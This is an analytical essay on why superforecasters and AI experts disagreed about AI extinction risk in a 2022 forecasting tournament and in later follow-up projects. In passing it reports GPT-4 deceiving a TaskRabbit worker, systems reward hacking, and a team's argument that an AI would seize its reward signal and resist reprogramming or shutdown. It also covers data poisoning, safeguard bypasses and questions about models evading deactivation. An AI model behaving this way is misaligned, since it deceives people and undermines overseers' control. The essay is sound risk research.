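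The timing makes GPT-4 a poor explanation of the gap. The tournament began in June 2022, when the model was still in training, and Karger and colleagues found that neither side's views changed materially over the next four months. If knowledge of GPT-4 had driven the experts' concern, their estimates should have risen from August onwards. A few OpenAI staff could have known earlier, because the company had tested the safety of unfinished versions before then, but they could hardly have moved the median. Only 29 AI experts answered the question on extinction, so the median was the 15th answer in order of size. If five of them had known about GPT-4 and all five had given answers above the median, leaving them out would put the median halfway between the 12th and 13th lowest answers.

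It is also unclear whether the findings would have raised a forecaster's estimate. The model's deception of the TaskRabbit worker was alarming, but its failure to self-replicate was reassuring, as was the effect of OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-4 produced abusive text in response to 0.73% of a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for its predecessor, and it answered forbidden requests 82% less often. OpenAI also reported that people could still get around these safeguards. Perhaps the most important thing the testers could have learned was how capable the model was. It scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom 10%. That result might have led a superforecaster who regarded recent progress as hype to reconsider, but it is unrelated to reward hacking or brittleness.

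### How much else was private?

Ganguli and colleagues reported that Anthropic's staff, in informal tests, had found successful types of attack that did not appear in the records they released. They described one and said they intended to document more. They also wrote that most organisations have strong reasons not to share red-teaming results, because they can be offensive or embarrassing, and that this problem would get worse as systems became more capable.

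In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, made a broader complaint in an open letter about their right to warn the public. One was Jacob Hilton, who had worked on TruthfulQA and InstructGPT. The signatories wrote that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and the risks of various harms. In their view, the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns and for protection from retaliation.

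OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep talking to governments and civil society. It pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline for employees.

The letter is some evidence that withheld knowledge existed, since people who ask for permission to speak evidently believe they have something to say. But it came from a small group who were worried enough to sign, 19 months after the tournament. It does not disclose the information itself, so a forecaster cannot tell from it whether the private findings were worse than the published ones would suggest.

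A forecaster who knows that companies withhold findings can already allow for them. To use invented numbers, suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the private findings would raise their estimate of extinction to 0.8%, and a three-in-four chance that they would lower it to 0.24%. Their current estimate should then be the weighted average, 0.2% plus 0.18%, or 0.38%, and learning only that the findings exist gives them no reason to change it. Withheld knowledge can explain why experts gave higher estimates only if enough of them had seen private results, and if those results were worse than the superforecasters had assumed.

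## What the tournament's forecasters were given and what they wrote

Published evidence of AI failures could affect the tournament's forecasts only if participants came across it in the background material, in their own reading or through one another. The teams' written arguments show that some of it reached them, but most of the discussion was about other subjects. Participants' later accounts raise doubts about how many of the AI experts had first-hand experience to share.

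### The background material

In a comment under Hadshar's post, a reader of the tournament's full report lists seven earlier estimates of AI risk that the organisers showed participants. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. One participant recalled seeing an estimate of 10% by the philosopher Toby Ord and a similar one by Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report on AI systems that seek power. Another remembered estimates from Ord and from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

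None of these people mentions a paper on reward hacking, a list of AI failures or a robustness score. They describe the material only in passing, so it may have contained such things. But a forecaster given only an estimate learns what somebody concluded, not which failures that person had seen or read about.

Carlsmith's report gives an argument, and evidence of AI failures is relevant to it. His first four premises concern advanced AI systems that can plan and act strategically.

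| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% |

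The product is about 14%. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2070, a broader outcome than extinction, was 5%. Experience with faulty systems is mainly relevant to the third and fourth premises. Someone who became certain of both and changed nothing else would raise the estimate to about 19% (5% divided by 0.4 × 0.65). Evidence of failures could therefore raise Carlsmith's estimate almost fourfold at most, though a forecaster who started with lower probabilities for those premises could move further.

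One participant thought that about an eighth of their group had followed the steps of Carlsmith's forecast using their own numbers. Anyone who worked through all of them had to estimate how likely AI systems were to end up with the wrong aims.

The reader who listed the earlier estimates suspected that they had pulled the experts towards 5%. They may also have discouraged very high forecasts. A participant who had put the risk of extinction at 22% thought many others had taken Ord's 10% as the most extreme respectable view and had not wanted to exceed it. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, below all the single figures except 0.05%, so the estimates evidently did not pull them up to 5%.

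### What the teams argued

Hadshar summarises 33 arguments from the teams' rationales, some for higher forecasts and some for lower, and quotes nine teams, numbered 336 to 344. The table sorts the arguments by subject.

| Subject | Number of arguments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that researchers had already found in AI systems | 2 | Poisoned training data; slow progress on robustness |
| What an advanced system would want | 6 | To prevent its own shutdown; to look for resources in space |
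| How fast AI will advance | 8 | Current methods may reach a dead end; recent progress beat predictions |
| Whether AI could kill so many people | 7 | Remote populations would survive; AI could design a pathogen |
| Efforts to make AI safe | 5 | Safety research is growing; companies put profit first |
| Whether people will hand over control, and whether regulation will work | 5 | Nobody will give AI control of nuclear weapons; efficiency will tempt people to hand over vital systems |

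Only two of the 33 arguments rest on observed faults. Nobody quoted uses the terms "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", or mentions the boat race or Krakovna's list. The six arguments about what an advanced system would want are theoretical, and most of them do not depend on any AI system having misbehaved.

The absence of reward hacking from the quotations is weak evidence that the teams overlooked it. The quotations come to a few thousand words, and participants wrote more than five million by Karger's estimate. If the teams mentioned reward hacking in ten sentences of their rationales, and the quotations were a random twentieth of all the sentences, the chance that none of the ten would appear is 0.95^10, or about 60%. However, the institute was trying to present the main arguments, so it would probably have quoted a passage about reward hacking if several teams had relied on it.

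### Reward tampering

The argument that comes closest to reward hacking is team 341's, about an advanced system that takes control of its own reward signal. The team attributes part of the argument to its AI expert. It wrote that in most plausible scenarios, tampering with the signal would be easier for the system than earning the reward as intended. People who noticed would probably want to reprogram the system or shut it down. The system would know this, and it could protect its reward only by stopping people from interfering. The expert thought the result would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

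The team also recorded a further step, in which the system tries to keep increasing its reward, needs more computing power to hold the ever larger number, and eventually turns all available matter into computers. This step is less convincing. Each extra bit of memory doubles the largest number a computer can store, so a single gigabyte could hold a reward more than two billion digits long. Most software also gives the reward a fixed amount of space, and a system that had reached the maximum would gain nothing from more memory. The earlier steps do not depend on this one, because the system might still fight to keep the reward it had.

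A reader can judge each step of the argument by thinking it through, without experience of training agents. DeepMind's essay had described reward tampering two years earlier. Practitioners might know better than others whether trained systems pursue reward so single-mindedly, but the team's quoted words do not address that question.

An AI expert had therefore presented an extreme form of reward hacking to a team, and the team understood it well enough to write it down. Some of its members kept their forecasts low because they expected that nobody would give AI sole control of nuclear weapons, and that people's awareness of the risks would prevent many of the imagined disasters. This fits the explanation that forecasters knew about the failures and gave them little weight.

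### Two observed faults with opposite conclusions

Team 344 used brittleness as a reason for a higher forecast. One member wrote that safety research did not seem to be keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and cited the Hypermind contest, in which forecasters had overestimated progress on robustness. The member called this evidence isolated and said the benchmark was only "somewhat related to AI safety".

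The contest's first questions had resolved on 30 June 2022, so the result was at most four months old when the tournament closed. At least one member of team 344 was following such research closely and drew the same worrying conclusion from it as Steinhardt. Other members of the team were not persuaded. One could not see AI being given enough control over anything dangerous. Another noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, both more than the 5,000 survivors needed for an outcome not to count as extinction.

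Team 341, by contrast, argued that data-poisoning attacks would slow the development of AGI and might at times reverse it, which Hadshar lists among the reasons for expecting less risk. In a poisoning attack, someone slips harmful examples into the data a system learns from. The team noted that researchers had already demonstrated such attacks on programs for image classification, speech recognition and language processing, and on reinforcement learning. It expected states, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners seeking computing power to attack advanced AI.

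A delay of this sort would lower the estimate only modestly. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 2060 and then carry the same small risk every year until 2100, a ten-year delay would leave 30 years of exposure instead of 40 and cut the total risk from 0.38% to about 0.29%. The quoted passage covers only the delay, but the system might also remain open to attack once it was in use, and whoever had poisoned its data could then make it do harm.

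Both teams knew about a real fault from published work but disagreed about whether it made AI more dangerous or just slower to arrive. Giving participants more papers about faults would not have settled this disagreement.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

Many of the quoted sceptics accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI system might turn against people, but doubted that it could drive them extinct. Seven of the nine teams made some version of this point. Team 339 called it perhaps the most common argument against extinction, and said that hunting down all but 5,000 people would take enormous resources. Team 343 argued that an AI system would not bother to exterminate people in remote places because, like raccoons, they would pose little or no threat to it. Team 336 added that the world's armed forces would try to stop an AI system while it was still gathering factories and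 raw materials.

Other participants replied that an advanced system might invent technologies nobody has thought of, or might kill people as a side effect. Team 338 imagined a system that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

Judging by the tournament's medians, this dispute seems to explain little of the gap. Each group's median forecast for extinction by 2100, divided by its median for catastrophe, gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction.

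| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction, if there is a catastrophe | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The two groups nearly agree on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill almost everyone if it had killed a tenth of humanity. They disagree mostly about whether such a catastrophe will happen. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. Knowledge of AI failures could still matter to the disagreement, because it bears much more on the chance of a catastrophe than on whether remote tribes would survive one.

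Arguments about timing, control and regulation do bear on that chance. Some members of team 337 thought current AI research was a dead end for AGI. Optimists on the team expected regulation to develop if AI became a risk, but pessimists did not think regulation was possible. Someone on team 338 wrote that a human would always be kept in the loop. Others on that team pointed out that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, which would encourage them to give AI a larger part in the decision.

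Forecasters who expected faults could also expect defences against them. Team 339 noted that AI safety had become a popular subject and might produce breakthroughs, and that people tend to underestimate defence when they have no base rate. But someone on team 336 worried that ordinary engineering could not control such rapid progress, and that people might get few chances to correct a mistake. An experienced engineer's sense of how often repairs last would have been useful here, but none appears in the quoted arguments.

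Some teams also distrusted experts in general. Team 340 wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had often been extremely optimistic about progress, and that all expert forecasts should be treated sceptically. Team 342 cited a "lack of real experts" in the field as a reason to give less weight to people who expect AGI soon. When people cannot put what they know into words, their colleagues have to take it partly on trust, as the Glasgow physicists did when they believed the Moscow measurements before seeing a high reading themselves. Teams that discounted expert judgement would have accepted only what the experts could put into words.

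### Had the AI experts trained AI systems?

To find experts, the organisers approached groups working on existential risk, university departments, and research laboratories at universities and companies. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organisers offered places to those they judged most expert.

In a survey of participants, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters said they had spent more than 200 hours (five full-time weeks) in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. These figures are a poor guide to practical experience with AI, because the survey covered experts on all the risks, and someone who trained commercial AI models all year might truthfully have reported no hours.

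Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who had found many colleagues dismissive of recent progress in AI, was unimpressed by the experts he met. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of them. It seemed to him that the organisers had chosen people for having a respectable publication on one of the catastrophic risks. He expected such people to do better than random guesses, but maybe not by much.

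The institute stated that its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. McCluskey's account could still be true, because, as he stressed, he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. If six experts had trained large AI systems and the organisers had spread them at random over nine teams, each team would have had a 49% chance of containing none. With 16 such experts, the chance would have been 15%. One person's failure to notice any such experts is therefore mild evidence that there were few.

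The AI experts' participation is also uncertain. A reader of the full report noted that 51% of the experts dropped out at some stage, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the 32 AI experts had been divided evenly, each of the nine teams would have had three or four. But Team 341 wrote of "the team's AI expert", which may mean only one was still active when it wrote its rationale.

A participant who doubted the high estimates reached a similar judgement to McCluskey's. They thought most of those worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious technical criticism of their position. McCluskey was concerned about AI himself and was describing people who mostly leaned towards his view, so his judgement is less likely to reflect the tendency each side may have to think its opponents ignorant.

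The tournament's labels did not cleanly separate people who knew machine learning from those who did not. One participant, who reports having a doctorate in the subject, took part as a superforecaster and argued for low risk. This person argued on general grounds that even all the world's governments acting together could not kill everyone, and that businesses adopt new technology slowly, citing the decades it took for personal computers to show up in productivity statistics. The participant also made a technical argument that adding a penalty to a system's algorithm could limit the risk.

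We might expect someone with practical knowledge of reward hacking to distrust that remedy. Pan and colleagues had penalised agents for shooting in a video game, and some of the agents exploited a bug instead. This is only one participant, who described their own background, and a doctorate does not guarantee experience of such failures. Still, the example counts against the idea that technical training reliably makes people more worried.

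If few of the AI experts had trained AI systems, tacit knowledge can explain little of the gap unless they had learned it second-hand. They could have, since researchers at think tanks often know people at AI companies, and years of conversation with practitioners can give someone interactional expertise. But an expert who had learned this way might still have been unable to pass it on, like the go-betweens who knew every detail of the laser but had never built one. And if conversation was enough to teach the experts, it could also have taught the superforecasters, given enough time and willingness on both sides.

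### What McCluskey could not put into words

McCluskey gives the most direct testimony that something important was not communicated. After the tournament, he wrote that in 2022 he had much less evidence he "could reasonably articulate" for his view that people were underestimating AI. He had wanted to show what share of human thinking the most general AI system of the day could replace. His impression was that this share had grown faster than linearly, from under 1% a decade earlier to around 10% in 2022, but he had not managed to support this with solid evidence.

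This sounds like tacit knowledge, since he had a judgement that affected his forecast and could not give others adequate grounds for it. But he was trying to convey how much AI could do, and someone could have shared his impression without knowing anything about reward hacking or brittleness.

McCluskey, who also took part as a superforecaster, attributes his perspective partly to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He had spent so much time there that he had mostly forgotten smart people still thought recent advances were hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. He apparently got his sense of AI's progress from reading and discussion, which any other forecaster could have done.

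His difficulty also eased quickly. By 2023 he could point to OpenAI's effort to stop its models from giving out napalm recipes or violating people's privacy, which he thought almost equalled its effort to make them powerful. In Collins's terms, his knowledge in 2022 resembled the laser builders' knowledge of inductance, which became easy to write down once someone understood its importance. His impression may also have been only a guess that later events happened to support.

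McCluskey's one clear success in persuasion relied on published work. One participant thought it was a great mystery how an AI system could ever understand causes and effects. He had not read Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causality. After McCluskey referred him to Pearl's work, he found it conceivable that the problem had a solution. McCluskey suspected that he had other, similar objections that never came up.

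Another superforecaster recalled a great deal of discussion about AI that didn't change people's minds. This participant also saw few minds change on natural pathogens and nuclear weapons, where they thought nearly everyone was working from the same basic information.

In a clearer case of knowledge not reaching the forecasters, a participant who joined as a biology expert says they rated biological catastrophe as more likely than the superforecasters did, because of advances in synthetic biology. The participant could not convince them, partly because of the tournament's policy on hazardous information. Hadshar also reports that the organisers kept the question about catastrophes from engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because of funders' concerns about such information. The biologist's knowledge could have been written down, but at least part of it was withheld. McCluskey and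 the other participants who describe the AI discussions do not mention a similar restriction on them.

### Fifty-nine questions

The tournament left little time for any one subject. McCluskey and others count 59 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172, presumably because it counts each date and part of a question separately. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Someone who divided 40 hours equally among 59 questions would have had about 41 minutes for each, including reading, writing and replying to others.

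McCluskey says the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions but encouraged them to look at more. Participants did not have to divide their time equally, but if they had, 15 questions in 40 hours would have allowed two hours and 40 minutes each. That is enough to read the DeepMind essay and browse Krakovna's list, but hardly enough to study the papers that measured reward hacking as well. McCluskey would have preferred to drop most of the questions and discuss a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He says the discussion phases lasted nearly three months and thinks most of their value came in the first two weeks.

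Effort was also uneven. One participant estimated that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and recalled a member who said that human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another saw forecasts in which an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the second period includes the first. One answer gave the number of people who would ever live in the future as below 100. A third participant withdrew after finding that nobody in the group, themselves included, had started a real discussion. By contrast, a member of another team recalled several highly detailed rationales and acceptable effort from most colleagues. These recollections come from people who chose to comment afterwards, so they cannot show how common each experience was.

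Experts and superforecasters met late in the tournament. One participant recalled that by then everyone had been working for months, and that posting on the forum, which was required in the first team stage, had become optional. Many of the people best able to explain how AI systems fail may have stopped writing before the superforecasters could question them.

Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that written comments would change people's minds. He had often changed his own mind in conversation, but could not recall ever doing so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up a chat server and arrange calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. He acknowledged that this would have been hard to organise and that researchers would have found the conversations harder to analyse.

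The builders of the TEA laser learned how to build it through visits and telephone calls, after written accounts had failed them. If any of the AI experts in the tournament had tacit knowledge, they had to convey it in writing to people who were also answering dozens of other questions. Under those conditions, the two groups would probably have kept disagreeing whether or not the experts knew something important.

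## Two later attempts to close the gap by reading and conversation

Two later projects gave forecasters more time to study AI risk and a fuller case for concern than the tournament had. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid sceptics and worried experts to discuss AI for eight weeks. In a project that began in 2022, the company Good Judgment had superforecasters review a long report on AI systems that seek power. If superforecasters gave low estimates in the tournament mainly because they had not heard the case for concern, both projects should have raised their estimates a good deal.

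### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

The organisers drew the sceptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They looked for people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others, and chose nine superforecasters and two domain experts. For the worried group, they wanted people likely to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first names. The organisers then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who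 knew about AI. They published the participants' views under aliases, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 11 worried experts had trained an AI system.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year.

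To prepare, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, which argues broadly about how AI could transform the world but does not record how AI systems fail. They also read other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Each participant had a one-hour video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, and moderators led about 35 of these calls. Most of the sceptics attended three one-hour sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

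| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, while another raised theirs only to correct a typing error. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave the political response to AI as their reason, rather than anything the sceptics had said. GPT-4 had come out two weeks before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to take notice.

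The sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of 1.2. The tournament's median superforecaster's odds would have to rise by a factor of about 8 to reach the experts' median. Even the groups' small movement towards each other may have little to do with persuasion, because the organisers had picked people from opposite ends of the range, and extreme estimates tend to move towards the middle when people estimate again.

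### Understanding an argument without accepting it

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The one closest to unread evidence is that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough, or had not understood each other's arguments. To check this, the researchers asked everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side. The arguments people gave for their own side largely matched those their opponents gave for it. Sceptics could explain, for instance, that the other side thought AI alignment was technically hard, that progress had been faster than predicted, and that competition might make developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues took this, along with the hours people had put in, as moderate evidence that poor engagement was not the cause.

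A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried experts' views left out the experts' first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues allow that understanding may go deeper than being able to summarise an argument, and that this deeper level may take longer to reach. Interactional expertise would be one example. They could have tested the sceptics for it with an imitation game, which is much harder than listing three arguments.

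At least one sceptic, whom the researchers call Dean, knew about reward hacking and found it reassuring. Dean mentioned programs that learn to stand still in a Mario game because their designers defined the training objective badly and doing nothing is the easiest way to satisfy it. Dean expected what worried people call power-seeking to similarly make a system perform worse rather than make it a skilled deceiver. Dean thought a system without superhuman ability could not deceive people well and would get caught.

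Dean's example covers faults that developers can easily see, but not the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera, where the fault was that it looked successful to the person judging it. Still, Dean had not overlooked the evidence. Stella, a worried participant, used the same general kind of failure to argue that a system could copy human behaviour throughout training without sharing the thinking behind it, then act in unintended ways when conditions changed.

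### Questions that might settle the matter by 2030

The researchers also asked whether the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. They called a question a crux if learning its answer would change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions and asked participants to spend about ten minutes forecasting each one. They then selected four for participants to spend about an hour each on.

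For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the remaining figure from a rule that any consistent set of beliefs must obey, where p is the chance of the event:

current risk = p × risk if the event happens + (1 − p) × risk if it does not

A good crux is a question whose answer is quite uncertain and would change people's estimates of extinction risk. Asking about an event that would alarm everyone but almost certainly won't happen changes those estimates little on average.

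The best question for bringing the sides together was about ARC Evals (now called METR), a project that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether ARC Evals or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could, outside the laboratory, find effective ways to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off. The researchers compared each of the 11 sceptics with each of the 11 worried experts. For 49 of the 121 pairs, this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other that would resolve by 2030.

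In the median pair, a worried expert called Yael put existential catastrophe at 22.9% and a sceptic called Blake put it at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, which would widen the gap to about 30.3 points. If they did not, Yael would go down to 19.4% and Blake would hardly change, leaving a gap of 19.2 points. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts of the event, 31.5% and 15%, into a single probability of 22.17%. The expected gap is then

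0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

which is 1 point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap. They apparently measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applied the resulting percentage to the gap in points. Most of the expected agreement would come from Yael growing less worried after years without the feared result, not from Blake becoming alarmed. The researchers concluded that events before 2030, at least the ones they asked about, explain little of the disagreement over 2100.

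### Would evidence of misbehaviour move the sceptics?

Several questions were about misbehaviour that people might observe by 2030. None was about reward hacking, and only one touched on brittleness. That question was whether a capable language model would exist that never describes violence whatever the input, with the claim supported by both resistance to adversarial examples and sound theory. No question was about what participants should conclude from the failures already on record. The table gives each group's median answers, and the medians in a row can come from different people.

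| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15% / 5% | 18% / 21.3% | 0.22% / 0.1% |
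| Developers try to disable a system costing at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Four peer-reviewed examples show models adopting subgoals useful for almost any aim | 65% / 14% | 21% / 21% | 0.15% / 0.1% |
| AI kills people in two separate events, with more deaths the second time | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| A capable language model never describes violence, and theory explains why | 10% / 5% | 8% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

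The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the three dangerous abilities. That is a likelihood ratio of about 10, more than the tournament's gap requires. A published test result could therefore have a large effect on sceptics who had never trained a model, which would be surprising if the important evidence could not be conveyed in print. However, the median sceptic gave this result only a 1% chance, and some sceptics would barely change their forecasts if it happened. One sceptic, James, pointed out that a model might barely meet the test's criteria and might never use the abilities to hurt anyone, and that people would probably respond by strengthening safeguards.

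Published research on models' goals would change estimates much less. Four peer-reviewed examples of models adopting generally useful subgoals, such as gathering resources, would leave the median worried expert's estimate unchanged and raise the median sceptic's only slightly. One worried participant thought such behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate. A sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to demonstrate it, and thought more such papers would only make people unwilling to let AI act on its own.

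The language-model question divided the groups more clearly. A model with guaranteed good behaviour would cut the worried experts' median estimate to 8%, mainly because several of them thought that building one would require understanding much better how such models work. The median sceptic's estimate would not change, so the sceptics were evidently not relying on engineers to solve this problem.

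Like the tournament teams that discounted expert judgement, most of the sceptics would not take the tacit knowledge of AI alignment researchers on trust. If at least three of five named researchers halved their estimates of extinction risk, the median estimate among the worried experts would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they were not convincing now, a change in their opinion might not be a reason to follow them. The sceptics would respond more to superforecasters, and their median estimate would rise to 1% if that of the tournament's superforecasters reached 5% or more.

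People may not revise their estimates in the way they say they would. When the worried experts spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing people, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if that happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%. They often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered them during the project because politicians had begun to take notice. Rosenberg and colleagues also dropped 13 sets of answers, 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent.

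### Different futures and different kinds of argument

The groups agreed more about the long run than their main forecasts suggest. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among worried experts. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts 40%, that AI would cause a very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The worried experts expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics thought it was spread over the centuries. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

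Sceptics thought AI might remain a tool, or that people might control it well or decide not to use it widely. They also expected a long delay between a machine that thinks well and one that can manage the physical world. They pointed to self-driving cars, for example, where the last few difficult tasks had taken so long. Knowing about reward hacking helps little in judging most of these points.

It is more relevant to how AI might cause extinction. The researchers asked about different causes separately, and the groups' medians differed most for extinction caused by an AI system acting without anyone intending harm.

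| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned figure divided by sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People misuse AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

Many sceptics accepted that AI could develop dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to expect those rather than harmless ones. Worried experts argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and protect itself. Experience of training models might help people judge which view is more realistic. The table cannot show whether the worried experts relied on such experience, and Rosenberg and colleagues report mostly theoretical arguments from them on this point.

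The researchers' last explanation was that the two sides disagree about much more than AI. Sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and expected the world to change slowly. Worried experts gave such reasoning more weight and pointed out that less intelligent species had often died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues saw signs of this difference throughout the project but did not test it separately. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the worried side may rely on theory because it is predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point to the past. If so, the two sides could argue differently even if they had the same general habits of thought.

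### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which some tournament participants had used, cites reward hacking as part of its evidence. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, working alone, gave estimates for each of its six premises. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. The reviewers later discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own estimates, and Good Judgment collected final estimates in May 2023. Carlsmith describes this procedure in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and mentions no sessions with outside AI researchers.

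Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The superforecasters' figures are medians.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 50% | 58% |
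| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Reward hacking is most relevant to the third premise, on which the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith. If they had missed the evidence that AI systems are hard to align, they should have given that premise a lower probability than he did. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives 10% for the superforecasters in May 2023 and 14% for Carlsmith, so they nearly agree on the chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage.

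They disagree about what happens next. Carlsmith thought such failures were eight times as likely to end with humans losing power. That outcome depends on whether people can stop dangerous systems in time, and an engineer who knows how often repairs fail might have something to add. As Carlsmith points out, the last premise depends partly on values, since people can agree on what would happen to humanity and still disagree about whether to call it a catastrophe.

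The superforecasters' direct overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their six medians, 0.2%. The direct estimate had been 0.3% in the first round, and its rise was the largest in either project. Discussion may not have caused the rise, because the May group included new people and GPT-4 had come out between the rounds.

Carlsmith also published each reviewer's first estimates. The median for the third premise was 65% among the ten superforecasters whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts and 40% among the others, but for the fourth premise it was 13.5% among the AI experts and 40% among the others. The AI experts thus thought safe systems would be harder to build but expected less damage from unsafe ones. Their median overall estimate was 0.15%, no higher than the other superforecasters' median of 0.2% to 0.4%, which depends on how one reads three vague answers. These groups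 are very small, and the AI experts' overall estimates ranged from zero to 15%. Good Judgment's label also does not show which of them had trained a model.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat because superforecasters as a group had arrived at lower figures, but he found little in the arguments in their reviews to change his mind. He thought much of the disagreement was about "how much weight do you give to various considerations", which is harder to argue about than which considerations matter. He suspected that good forecasters might have their greatest advantage in this kind of weighing.

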